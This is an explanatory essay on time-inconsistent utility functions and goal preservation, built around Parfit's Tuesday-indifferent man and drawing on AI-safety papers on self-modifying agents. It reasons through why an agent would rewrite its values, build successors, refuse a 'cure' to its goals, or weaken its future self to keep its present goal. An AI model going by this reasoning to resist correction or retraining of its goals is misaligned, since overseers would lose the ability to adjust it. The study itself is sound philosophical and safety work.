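# Why an agent whose utility function changes over time may replace its future self to preserve its present goal

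## What does it mean for a utility function to change over time?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Economists and computer scientists usually use one function for an agent's whole life, but some agents have preferences that change over time, and they can predict the change. For example, a smoker who resolves on Sunday night to quit can predict what she will want on Monday morning. Such an agent has to plan around a later self who will have different preferences and full control of the same body and bank account. If it can also rewrite its own preferences, or build something to act in its place, its present goals may give it a reason to do so before the change arrives. The argument's central example is an imaginary man described by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) in *Reasons and Persons*.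 He dreads pain in the ordinary way, except that he cares nothing about pain on a future Tuesday.

### A weight for each day

A utility function needs something to rank. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use whole histories. In their model an agent and its environment take turns: the agent acts, the environment returns a percept (whatever the agent then observes), and so on without end. A history is the full record of these exchanges, and the utility function attaches one number to each infinite history. To make that number manageable, they assume that it is a sum of smaller ones, an instantaneous utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for each step, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less:

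$$\tilde u=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,u(h_{<t})$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. One list of weights ($1, \gamma, \gamma^2$ and so on) serves this agent for good.

For the weights to change, they need a second index, for the day on which the agent does the weighing. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, supply one. Their agent, at age $k$, values a stream of rewards $r$ at $\sum_{t=k}^{\infty} d^k_t r_t$, and the weights $d$ may differ from one age to the next. In terms of days, the same idea is

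$$U_t=\sum_{s\ge t} w_t(s)\,u(s)$$

where $U_t$ is the utility function that the agent has on day $t$, $u(s)$ is how well day $s$ goes for it, and $w_t(s)$ is the weight that the agent on day $t$ gives to day $s$. A weight of zero means that the day does not count at all. The sum starts at day $t$ because nothing the agent chooses now can alter the days before it.

The numbers in this formula can change without changing what the agent prefers. Lattimore and Hutter point out that multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. For example, an agent might count each day at 90% of the day before. On Monday it gives Wednesday a weight of 0.81 and Thursday 0.729, and on Tuesday it gives them 0.9 and 0.81. Both weights have grown, but Wednesday still counts for one ninth more than Thursday, so the agent's preference between a treat on Wednesday and another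 on Thursday stays the same. A utility function is non-constant only when the agent ranks the same outcomes differently at different times.

### Odd dates, shifting weights and new information

A utility function can weight dates strangely and still be constant over time. Someone who ignores Tuesdays would, on every day of the week including Tuesday, choose agony on a Tuesday over a headache on a Wednesday, so $w_t(\text{Tuesday})=0$ for every $t$. Lattimore and Hutter give a more ordinary example, an agent with a fixed lifetime that gives weight 1 to every step before some step $m$ and 0 to every step from $m$ on. This agent always agrees with its earlier self about which steps count, so it never revises a plan merely because time has passed.

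*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that values any sum of money by dividing it by one plus the number of days it must wait. The agent will have a choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, it values the 16 at 16/2 = 8 and the 30 at 30/3 = 10, so it hopes that it will wait. On Tuesday, it values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16. The agent made no arithmetic error, and its preference reversed only because a day passed. An agent is time-inconsistent in this sense when its present and later selves rank the same available plans differently, though neither has learned anything new.

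This agent uses the same rule on both days, dividing by one plus the delay, but its utility function still changes. Plans concern outcomes on particular dates, such as an operation on Tuesday, and the weight the agent gives to such an outcome changes from one day to the next. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023), a paper on planning by agents whose discounting changes, explains that a hyperbolic discounter (the usual name for an agent with this kind of rule) applies the same sequence of weights every day, counted from today, and so treats different future dates inconsistently. The rule itself can also change. The same paper gives the example of a young person who has observed older people and expects their own way of discounting to change in middle age.

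New information can also change an agent's plan without changing its utility function. Everitt and colleagues distinguish an agent's utility function from its belief, which gives the probability of each next percept. A patient whose goal on both Monday and Tuesday is to have as little pain as possible may still move her operation to Wednesday because she has heard that the Wednesday surgeon uses a better anaesthetic.

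The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, draws a related distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and subgoals, which it will routinely revise as it learns. This distinction is often hard to draw in people. He notes that we may not know precisely what our final goals are, so some of what looks like a new value may be a better understanding of an old one. He also gives an example of real change. Someone deciding to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children at the time.

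### Parfit's hedonist

Parfit's man is a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. In the passage Bostrom quotes, he "never cares about possible pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday", but during each Tuesday he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday-Indifference. The man would choose a painful operation on the coming Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday.

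Parfit rules out the easy explanations for the man's preference. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, agrees that it will be just as much him who suffers, and knows that "Tuesday" is an arbitrary name in a conventional calendar. Parfit concludes that this pattern of concern is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is. He needs only the weaker claim that someone with these preferences could still be excellent at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. That is enough to begin an argument about self-replacement, because such an agent can foresee its own change and plan for it.

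This table shows the weights the man gives to three days. Each row is the day on which he assigns the weights, and each column is the day he assigns them to.

| He weighs on | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday | past | 1 | 1 |
| Wednesday | past | past | 1 |

The weight in the Tuesday column is 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, while the weight in the Wednesday column is 1 on both days. No positive multiplier turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), so the ranking has changed and his utility function is non-constant. Suppose the pain of a Tuesday operation has utility −10 and the pain of a Wednesday operation has utility −1. On Monday he scores them at 0 × (−10) = 0 and 1 × (−1) = −1, so he books Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he scores them at −10 and −1, and would much rather have the Wednesday operation. By Wednesday he is indifferent to pain on the next Tuesday,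 because it is a future Tuesday and has weight 0 again.

The weight he gives Tuesday has to be exactly zero, because Parfit's man always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. If on Monday he gave Tuesday a weight of even 0.01, he would choose Wednesday's pain over a Tuesday pain more than a hundred times as bad.

Changing one cell of the table, the 1 that he gives Tuesday on Tuesday, to a 0 turns him into the steady man who ignores Tuesdays all week. The two cases are easy to confuse, but *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to the philosopher Sharon Street, separates them. If the man's preferences flip at midnight, his earlier stages plot to put the agony on Tuesday, and his Tuesday stage tries to undo the plot. The post sets this version aside as a complication and turns to a man who stays indifferent on Tuesdays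 as well, because it is about whether the preference is irrational. The version in which his preferences flip is the one that matters for self-replacement. It is also the more natural reading of Parfit, whose man cares normally throughout every Tuesday.

Street's own character, Indy, is different again, at least as *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* presents him. Every Tuesday Indy feels a Buddhist-like detachment from pain. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that his pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it must be Tuesday. Indy on Monday and Indy on Tuesday don't disagree. In the notation above, $u(s)$, how bad the day is for him, differs on Tuesdays, and the weights could be 1 throughout.

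### Replacing a later self, or binding it

An agent may foresee a shift in its weights and want its later choices to serve its present utility function. On Monday, for instance, Parfit's man may expect his Tuesday self to cancel the operation. Self-replacement means altering oneself, or building a successor, so that later choices serve one's present utility function. It is a form of goal preservation, which means acting so that one's present final goal continues to guide later choices.

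Miller and Yampolskiy describe the alteration for a discounter like theirs. The agent rewrites its rule so that it divides by one plus the delay plus $m$, where $m$ is the number of days since the rewrite. If it does this on Monday, then on Tuesday $m$ is 1, so 16 at once is worth 16/2 = 8 and 30 a day later is worth 30/3 = 10. These are the same values as on Monday, and the agent now waits for the 30. Every later self will use Monday's weights. Parfit's man would do the same by copying the 0 from Monday's row into Tuesday's, which would turn him into the steady man who ignores Tuesdays.

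He might instead build a second agent with the frozen weights and hand over control, or let a copy with those weights take his place. These routes are equivalent for the argument, because $U_t$ ranks what happens and they all lead to the same later choices. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that face agents who are part of the world they reason about, makes the general point that such an agent's future self is just another part of its environment, and that there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same. Bostrom suggests that for software agents, which can easily switch bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves, continuity of goals might be a key aspect of survival, and preserving a particular body need not matter much.

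In a formal model by Everitt and colleagues, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of what will govern the next step, either a new policy (a complete rule for picking actions) or a new utility function. These two options are nearly equivalent because, at least in the standard setting, any policy can be matched with a utility function that takes its maximum value exactly when the agent's latest action follows that policy. An agent that can choose its later utility function can therefore also choose how it will behave later.

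They also explicitly assume that utility depends on what the agent does in the world and what it perceives, and never on the record of its modifications. This assumption makes the route irrelevant. An agent that wants to remain unaltered violates it and will care a lot about which route it takes. Parfit's hedonist is a less clear case because he cares about his own experiences, so a copy serves him only if the copy's experiences on Wednesday count as his. Altering himself raises that doubt much less, so it is probably the safer version of the example.

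Commitment restricts the later self's choices or changes their consequences without changing what the later self wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives examples of both. Someone who keeps spending her retirement money can join a scheme that pays part of her salary into a fund, with a penalty for withdrawals and a month's notice to leave. Odysseus told his companions to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without being able to go to them. If he had instead removed his desire to go to them, he could have listened untied, but that would have been self-replacement. For Parfit's man, a large non-refundable deposit on the Tuesday operation would be a commitment, while a pill that kept him indifferent through Tuesday would be self-replacement.

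A commenter on *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrated both commitment and self-replacement with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. The agent learns that someone will overwrite its goal within two years. If it cannot stop the change, it could commit its later self to the old goal by locking money in an account that opens only after it has produced a set number of paperclips. Its later self would then make paperclips to get the money. Or it could replace itself by building new paperclip maximisers to carry on the work.

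Some forms of commitment come close to replacing the future self. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an agent might reduce its future self's intelligence or corrupt the information that self receives, so that the weakened self follows the old plan because it knows its predecessor was the better decision-maker. This is a drastic change to the agent, and it could easily backfire if the weakened self meets a situation the plan did not cover. But it counts as commitment because it leaves the later self's utility function unchanged.

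## Why would an agent indifferent to future Tuesdays replace its Tuesday self?

The argument that Parfit's man would replace his later self comes from an April 2012 exchange on LessWrong, in which the commenters Manfred and DuncanS discussed what he would do if he could rewrite his own preferences. A LessWrong post had quoted the conclusion of *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), which the philosopher John Danaher had just published. It criticizes Bostrom's paper defending the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Danaher doubted that a very capable agent could maintain a pattern of concern as odd as that of Parfit's man.

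Manfred thought that the indifference, on the usual interpretation, amounts to a mistake in addition, because the agent leaves out future Tuesdays when it adds up the expected value of an option. He argued that even a clever agent could not correct this by turning itself into an ordinary hedonist if it used only causal decision theory, which rates an act by the results it would cause. On any day but Tuesday, starting to care about Tuesdays would not increase the total that the agent is trying to raise, because that total excludes Tuesdays, and on Tuesday it is too late. Manfred allowed that an agent with a different decision theory might make the change on any day.

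DuncanS replied that the problem is that the man's utility function changes over time. If he is indifferent today to what happens on future Tuesdays, he will also think it bad that his later self will care. So he will replace himself with a self that is indifferent to every Tuesday, including the one it is living through, which preserves the goal he has today.

DuncanS's diagnosis fits the case better. The axioms of expected utility theory require an agent's preferences at any one time to be consistent, but they don't specify what the agent should care about, so a ranking that ignores Tuesdays can satisfy all of them. On Monday, the man correctly adds up everything he cares about. The problem arises only on Tuesday, when he cares about different things and adds those up instead.

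### Ten units on Tuesday or one on Wednesday

Suppose that on Tuesday the man will have to choose between 10 units of pain that day and 1 unit on Wednesday. He knows on Monday that the choice is coming. He cannot make it then, but he can take a pill that permanently sets the weight he gives to every Tuesday to 0, even while it is Tuesday.

Without the pill, his Tuesday self compares −10 with −1 and chooses 1 unit of pain on Wednesday. His Monday self gives Wednesday's pain full weight, so he scores this outcome at −1. With the pill, his Tuesday self gives Tuesday's pain no weight, compares 0 with −1 and chooses the 10 units on Tuesday, which his Monday self scores at 0. The pill is therefore worth 1 unit to him on Monday, and he will accept any smaller loss to get it. If the pill gives him a headache of 0.9 units on Monday, he still prefers to take it because he scores the outcome at −0.9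 instead of −1, even though his total pain rises from 1 unit to 10.9.

The same reasoning applies to any choice between $a$ units of pain on Tuesday and $b$ units on Wednesday, where $a$ is greater than $b$. The unaltered Tuesday self takes $b$ and the altered one takes $a$. On Monday the man values the pill at $b$, the Wednesday pain it spares him, even though it adds $a-b$ to his total pain. The size of the Tuesday pain has no effect on what he will pay. He would offer the same price to avoid 1 unit on Wednesday whether the alternative was 2 units on Tuesday or 1,000.

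The pill's side effects matter to him only if they fall on a day he cares about. If they all fell on Tuesday, he would accept them no matter how much they harmed him.

A permanent pill is also worth more to the man if the choice recurs. If he expects to face it every week for a year, his unaltered Tuesday selves will choose a total of 52 units of Wednesday pain. On the Monday before the first of these Tuesdays, he would accept up to 52 units of pain to prevent that, even though the pill would raise his total pain from 52 units to 520. If he thinks there is only a 10% chance of facing the choice once, he would still accept up to 0.1 units of pain for the pill.

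### Why he refuses the cure

Suppose he could instead take a different pill, a cure that makes him give every Tuesday a weight of 1, whatever day it is. Manfred had this reform in mind. The table compares the three options he has on Monday.

| On Monday he | On Tuesday he chooses | His Monday score | Total pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | 1 unit on Wednesday | −1 | 1 |
| takes the cure | 1 unit on Wednesday | −1 | 1 |
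| makes his indifference permanent | 10 units on Tuesday | 0 | 10 |

He would pay nothing for the cure, because his Tuesday self would choose Wednesday's pain anyway. In other cases the cure makes things worse by his count. If he had to choose on Monday, he would pick Tuesday's 10 units of pain without the cure and Wednesday's 1 unit with it. By his uncured values, the first scores 0 and the second −1, so he would pay to avoid the cure before such a choice.

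The man has reason to refuse the cure even on a Tuesday, when he is in pain. He wishes his earlier selves had cared about today, but no pill he takes now can change what they cared about. The cure would change only his concern for future Tuesdays, and even on a Tuesday he gives those a weight of 0. If he took it, then next Monday he might book a Wednesday operation with 1 unit of pain instead of a Tuesday operation with 10. By this Tuesday's weights, that is a loss of 1.

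Every self before a given Tuesday, such as 10 April 2012, gives that day a weight of 0. This includes the self of Tuesday 3 April, who, like every Tuesday self, counts pain on his own day but not on any later Tuesday. So if the pill first became available on 3 April, the man would still want it, provided that it left his concern for that day unchanged until midnight. Only the self of 10 April objects to ignoring 10 April, and by then his earlier selves have already had the chance to act.

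Once he has taken the pill, his weights are the same on every day, so he never has reason to undo his earlier plans. He is also reflectively stable, meaning that he would not change his goals if he could. Even if someone offered him the cure on a Tuesday, in the middle of the 10 units, he would see no benefit in it.

### When the Tuesday self's concern costs other days nothing

DuncanS went too far in one respect, because the man need not think it bad that his Tuesday self will care about Tuesday. Suppose the choice on Tuesday is between 10 units of pain and 2 units of pain that afternoon, with no effect on any other day. His Tuesday self will choose the 2 units. On Monday he scores both results at 0, so he has no objection to the choice and no reason to pay for a pill that might change it.

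By Monday's weights, caring about Tuesday is bad only when the Tuesday self spares itself by making other days worse. The pill is worth the total that those days would otherwise lose. In ordinary life, they will nearly always lose something. A painkiller bought on Tuesday uses money that the man could have spent on Wednesday, and an afternoon in bed leaves work for later in the week. DuncanS's conclusion therefore holds for almost any realistic Tuesday, but it depends on those losses. If they are smaller than the price of the pill, the man will not replace his Tuesday self.

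This also means the man need not make himself completely indifferent. He could build a Tuesday self that first does whatever is best for the other days and then, among options that are equally good for them, picks the one that hurts least on Tuesday. That self would still accept 10 units of pain on Tuesday to avoid 1 on Wednesday. But it would also take a painkiller that had no effect on the other days, which a completely indifferent self might not bother with. On Monday the man scores both designs the same, so his preferences give him no reason to choose one over the other.

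Even a completely indifferent Tuesday self would not behave recklessly all day. It would take its hand off a hot stove because the burn would still hurt on Wednesday. An observer might not notice anything strange about the man until he faced a choice like 10 against 1, where the harm stays within Tuesday.

### Parfit's charge of irrationality

Replacement ends the conflict between the man's selves, but he still prefers agony on a Tuesday to mild pain on a Wednesday. Parfit objects to this preference, not to the conflict. He writes that "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational", which applies equally to a man who has this preference every day of the week. By "irrational" Parfit means open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree.

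Parfit accepts that people can have good reasons to choose the worse of two pains. Someone may want to do penance or become tougher, or may believe that suffering will make them wiser. He also thinks simple likes and dislikes are not irrational, such as loving or hating cold showers, or being unable to bear the sound of squeaking chalk. His criticism applies to preferences between pains, when someone knows how bad each one will be and has to choose. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays can say only that he prefers the agony because it will be on a Tuesday, and the pill doesn't give him a better reason.

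Followers of David Hume reject this kind of criticism. They hold that a desire can be rationally criticized only when it rests on a false belief or some other error in reasoning about the facts, and Parfit's man makes no such error. Such views are now often called subjectivist. Chappell explains in *Parfit's Ethics* that subjectivists ground a person's reasons in their desires, and that the simplest versions do not allow rational evaluation of the desires themselves. On such a view, the man has good reason to take the pill on Monday, and once he has taken it, he has good reason to choose the 10 units.

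Parfit expects the objection that his case is too bizarre to be worth discussing, so he compares it with two cases closer to ordinary life. In the first, a man cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose 3 weeks of pain 13 months from now over 2 weeks of pain 11 months from now, because he counts the 3 weeks as 1.5. Parfit thinks it may be defensible to care less about a pain because it is further away, but it is much harder to see why a pain 53 weeks away should matter half as much as one 52 weeks away. In the second case, a man gives generously to victims of fires and floods within a mile of his home but does nothing for those a quarter of a mile further out. Both men, like the agent indifferent to future Tuesdays, draw an arbitrary line based only on when or where something happens.

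The man with the 12-month line would also have a reason to take the pill. Two months after he chooses, both periods of pain lie within the next year, so he counts both in full and wishes he had chosen the 2 weeks. If he can still switch, his earlier self has a reason to stop him. Freezing his earlier weights would hold him to the longer period of pain, and the line between 52 and 53 weeks would still be arbitrary.

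In a later interview, Parfit (1995) compared indifference to Tuesdays with the common habit of putting off an ordeal even though the delay will make it worse. He argued that the delay won't make the ordeal any less painful when it comes, or any less ours, and that its being worse is a reason not to put it off. Likewise, he said, agony is no less painful, and no less ours, because it falls on a Tuesday.

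Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson take a position between Parfit's and the subjectivists'. According to the abstract of their *Pure time preference* (2011) on PhilArchive, the date of an event may be a neutral ground for a preference even if it is not a rational one. A neutral ground presumably counts neither for nor against a preference. Parfit himself leaves some room for this. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants parsley on the moon just because they like the idea, and calls it an excellent whim. Preferring the Tuesday pain when two pains are equal could be a whim of this kind. Preferring 10 units of pain to 1 is harder to defend this way, because the 9 extra units are a reason against it, and a neutral ground cannot outweigh them.

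### Street's defence and Chappell's reply

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), as the philosopher Richard Chappell describes it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, distinguishes the man whose preferences flip at midnight from the man who stays indifferent on Tuesdays too. Street defends the second man, and the pill turns the first into the second. When the preferences flip, Chappell remarks, it is almost as though a new agent took over the man's body each Tuesday. This raises a moral question as well as a rational one, because the earlier selves may be wronging the Tuesday self when they arrange his agony against his will.

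Street's defence depends on imagining the agent's Tuesday in detail. He is still indifferent to the pain while he feels it, so he may be calm and have the sensation without suffering in the ordinary way. Street's example is Indy, whose detachment returns every Tuesday. It seems sensible for Indy to have his painful operations on the day when they won't make him suffer.

Chappell replies that this defence changes the case. If Indy doesn't suffer on Tuesdays, his preference may depend on how the pain feels and only happen to coincide with the day of the week. Chappell therefore asks us to imagine a man whose psychology is the same every day and whose preferences are about Tuesday itself. If this man mistook a Tuesday for a Wednesday, his pain would feel as agonising as on any other day.

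To separate the two characters, Chappell imagines an experience machine that can give a person any experience. The choice is between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, with the machine convincing the victim that it is Wednesday if necessary so that he cannot detach himself. A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays picks the intense suffering, by definition. If Indy picks the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks the intense suffering, he seemed reasonable before only because his detachment had always protected him. Chappell concludes that, either way, real indifference to future Tuesdays looks as irrational as ever.

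Chappell's reply succeeds against Indy as Chappell describes him, but it doesn't refute a subjectivist who accepts that a man who picks the intense suffering has made no mistake. The two sides then disagree about whether the badness of a pain gives the man a reason that doesn't depend on what he wants, and the experience machine cannot settle that.

The man could change his Tuesday self in two ways. A numbing pill would change $u$, how bad the day is for him. It would make him like Indy, detached from pain on Tuesdays, so the 10 units would hardly trouble him. The indifference pill would change $w$, how much he counts the day's badness. The pain would be just as bad, but it would no longer affect his choices. With either pill he takes the 10 units, and on Monday he scores both results at 0. If the indifference pill is a penny cheaper, he will therefore buy it and go through 10 units of suffering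 that the numbing pill would have prevented for a penny more.

A human being may be unable to feel agony and give it no weight. Disliking a sensation is a large part of what makes it painful, and the dislike normally comes with a wish for the sensation to stop. If the dislike cannot exist without the wish, any pill that removed the wish would also numb the pain, and replacement would harm the man much less than the figure of 10 suggests. But he may have to choose on Tuesday morning between an operation that afternoon and one the next day. He is not in pain when he chooses, so the pill only has to keep him indifferent for a few hours, and the operation can then hurt as much as it would on any other day.

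### Would a better planner lose the indifference?

Bostrom's claim is only about intelligence in the sense of skill at planning, so he does not need to decide between Parfit and Street. He allows that a fully rational agent might need something more, such as a sensitivity to objective reasons. Danaher calls this way of separating intelligence from rationality "a dubious definitional game". He argues that if Parfit's example works at all, it works because people very good at prediction and planning could not remain indifferent to their future Tuesday selves. He suggests that the indifference might conflict with the agent's other desires, with its beliefs about its future existence, or with some principle of choice that requires a connection to one's future self.

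The exchange on LessWrong gives a reason to expect the opposite. The man's indifference conflicts with his Tuesday desire for relief, but a good planner who foresees this on Monday can end the conflict by getting rid of the Tuesday desire. The indifference does not conflict with his beliefs either, since Parfit stipulates that the man knows he will be the one who suffers. A principle requiring concern for his future self would rule out the indifference, but skill at finding means to ends does not supply such a principle, and on Monday the man has no use for one. Better planning would only help him predict his Tuesday self's resistance sooner and find a cheaper pill to remove the desire behind it.

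This answer to Danaher covers only what the man would choose to do to himself, given the weights he already has. Thinking hard about pain might still change those weights without his planning it. But if Parfit's man could foresee on Monday that such reflection would make him care about Tuesdays, he would have the same reason to avoid it as he has to take the pill. Danaher says he has no idea whether anyone could create a superintelligent agent that is indifferent to future Tuesdays, and he suspects nobody will know until someone does.

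## When does preserving a goal require replacing the future self?

Parfit's man takes the indifference pill because, by Monday's weights, it saves him 1 unit of pain and costs him less than that. The same comparison works for any agent whose utility function will change. Let $L$ be what happens if the later self stays as it is, $R$ what happens if a replaced successor acts instead, and $c$ the cost of the change. On day $t$, replacement pays when

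$$U_t(R)-U_t(L)>c$$

The present self measures all three by the utility function it has on day $t$. The later self's opinion of $R$ is not part of the test, and a loss to the later self counts only if it falls on a day that the present self gives some weight. An agent that is unsure what its later self or its successor would do can use expected values.

Anything the present self dislikes about the change counts against taking the pill, as does the pill's price. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine someone who most wants to marry an extremely charitable person but finds such people tiring to live with because they put strangers ahead of their family. This person could remove the irritation only by ceasing to mind neglect from someone they love. They might reasonably decide that this would change them too much and put up with the irritation instead.

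### Proportional weights

If the successor would do exactly what the later self would have done, the left side of the test is zero and replacing the later self is pointless. So the agent needs to know whether it and its later self can disagree.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out which weights rule disagreement out. They call an agent's weights time-consistent if, in every environment their assumptions allow, the plans that are best by one day's weights are also best by any other day's. They proved that this holds if and only if, for each day $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k>0$ such that

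$$w_k(s)=\alpha_k\,w_1(s)\quad\text{for every } s\ge k$$

The weights on the remaining days may all grow or shrink together, but they must stay in the same proportions.

Proportional weights are sufficient for two selves to agree, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes a ranking. Lattimore and Hutter show that they are also necessary by constructing, for any two selves whose proportions differ, a choice on which they disagree. Suppose that on day 1 the agent values a reward on day 6 at 80% of the same reward on day 5, but that on day 5 it will value it at only 60%. If the choice is between a reward of 0.7 on day 5 and a reward of 1 on day 6, the day 1 self prefers the later reward, which it values at 0.8, while the day 5 self values that reward at only 0.6 and prefers the earlier one. When the later reward is 1, setting the earlier reward halfway between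 the two ratios always produces this disagreement.

Exponential discounting, which gives each day a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the previous day's weight, passes this test. On day $k$, day $s$ has weight $\gamma^{s-k}$. This is $\gamma^{1-k}$ times its weight on day 1, so $\alpha_k=\gamma^{1-k}$.

The Tuesday weights fail, because no multiple of Monday's 0 equals the 1 that the man gives Tuesday when it arrives. Lattimore and Hutter handle zeros in a separate step, by offering the agent a choice between no reward and a reward on the day in question. A self that gives the day no weight is indifferent, while one that gives it some weight prefers the reward, so their sets of best plans differ. But an indifferent self would give up nothing to influence that choice, so the man has a use for the pill only when another day is at stake.

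The economist Strotz gave an older and narrower result in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). In his example, drinking champagne next 26 September may have a special weight because the date is a certain distance away, or because it is his birthday. The birthday causes no inconsistency, since its importance stays the same as it approaches, but weighting by distance does unless the discounting is exponential. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the same result for discounting that depends on delay alone.

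Strotz's result doesn't cover Parfit's man, because Strotz explicitly left out any interaction between a day's distance and its calendar date. The man's weights have that interaction, since he gives a Tuesday no weight while it is still in the future, but does once it arrives. Lattimore and Hutter's result does cover him, because they let the whole list of weights change from one day to the next.

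The theorem also allows consistent agents that do not discount exponentially. Suppose an agent gives day $s$ a weight of $1/s^2$, whatever day it is now. On day 1 it counts tomorrow a quarter as much as today, and on day 10 it counts tomorrow about 83% as much. It becomes far more patient with age, yet it never changes a plan, because all its selves use the same list of weights.

Lattimore and Hutter also limit how much the first self can lose when its later selves disagree with it. They define regret as the reward lost, by the first self's weights, when each later self follows its own best plan instead of the first self's. This regret equals the left side of the replacement test when the successor carries out the first self's wishes perfectly. If each day's reward lies between 0 and 1, the regret is at most the sum of the changes in the weights from each day to the next. For an endless life,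 the limit also includes a remainder that they can make as small as they like by counting more days.

When Parfit's man looks ahead from Monday to the end of the week, only his weight on Tuesday changes, from 0 to 1. The pill is therefore worth at most 1 to him, which is the difference between the worst possible Tuesday and the best. This limit makes sense because his Tuesday self counts all the days of that week equally, and so would never take more from the other days than he gains on Tuesday. An agent whose weights drift only slightly, for instance through rounding errors in a computer, has correspondingly little reason to replace its future self.

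### Ten on day 2 or fifteen on day 3

Nobody is indifferent to future Tuesdays, but a milder pattern with the same structure is common. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, an economics paper of 1999, ask the reader to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, they write, but on 1 April most of us would put the work off. They call this present bias, and they use a model in which a person on day $t$ values a stream of utilities at

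$$\delta^t u_t+\beta\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\delta^s u_s$$

Here $\delta$ is the ordinary exponential discount factor and $\beta$ is an extra discount on all future rewards. If $\beta$ is 1, the agent is consistent over time. For example, if $\delta$ is 1 and $\beta$ is one half, the agent halves all future rewards, however distant they are.

On day 2 this agent will have a choice between 10 that day and 15 on day 3. On day 1 both rewards are in the future, so it values them at half, 5 and 7.5, and prefers to wait. On day 2 the 10 is immediate and counts in full, while the 15 is still valued at 7.5, so the agent takes the 10. Its weight on day 2 has risen from one half to 1 while its weight on day 3 has stayed at one half, a change that multiplying both weights by the same number can't produce.

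Replacing the future self would give the day-1 self a utility of 7.5 instead of 5, so the agent would give up at most 2.5 on day 1 to do it. The timing of the loss also matters. The agent would refuse to give up 3 on day 1, but it would agree to give up 4 on day 3, because on day 1 it counts that later loss as only 2.

The agent's two selves disagree only when the later reward is between one and two times the size of the earlier one. If the day-3 reward were 25, the day-2 self would value it at 12.5 and wait on its own. If it were 8, both selves would take the earlier reward of 10.

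### What else has to be true

An agent has a reason to replace its later self only if the two disagree and the agent's present goal is about outcomes, such as getting 15 on day 3. Suppose instead that the day-1 self wants the agent to get, each day, whatever it prefers that day. The day-2 self prefers the 10, so the day-1 self counts the 10 as a success and has no use for a pill. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent cannot find its later self's different choices acceptable, because a utility function that approved of those choices would not be the one it has now. Their argument is right for an agent that ranks rewards and dates, but it doesn't apply to one whose present goal is to satisfy its later preferences.

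An agent that defers to its later self's preferences may still end up replacing that self. If its goal is only to have satisfied preferences later, it might give its later self preferences that are very easy to satisfy. To avoid this, the goal would have to refer to what the later self would prefer if nobody had interfered with it.

The agent also has to foresee the change. If the day-1 self assumes that it will feel the same way tomorrow, it expects to wait for the 15 with or without the pill, so it places no value on the pill. O'Donoghue and Rabin similarly argue that only people who foresee their own inconsistency want to restrict their later choices. They think that most people foresee this inconsistency but underestimate it. A day-1 self that estimates a 30% chance of taking the 10 would value the pill at 0.75, less than a third of its actual worth by that self's own weights.

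The selves must also disagree over a choice that will still be open to the later self. If the person offering the rewards demands a final answer on day 1, the agent chooses the 15 and nothing remains for the day-2 self to decide. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem covers every possible environment, so weights that fail its condition need not cause trouble in the agent's actual environment. In one environment they describe, an agent that counts only the present step and the next one can stop at step 1 for a reward of 1/2, at step 2 for 2/3, at step 3 for 3/4, and so on. At every step it plans to stop at the next, so it never stops and gets nothing. Many game-playing programs also look only a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency in them seems rare, presumably because few games arrange rewards this way.

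Access to a bank can also remove a disagreement between an agent's present and future selves over which payment to take. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially, however it weights its own experiences. In their example, an agent must choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. If it can borrow at 1% a day, its Tuesday self can choose the 30, borrow 29.70 against it and spend that at once, so both selves now prefer the 30. They may still disagree about when to spend the money.

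Even a real and open disagreement may concern nothing that the present self cares about. The agent that counts only the present step and the next is an example. At step 5, it will have to choose between 0.5 immediately and 0.6 at step 6. Its step-4 self wants the 0.5, because step 6 is beyond its horizon, and its step-5 self wants the 0.6. But at step 1 the agent gives steps 5 and 6 a weight of 0, so it would not give up anything to settle the choice in advance.

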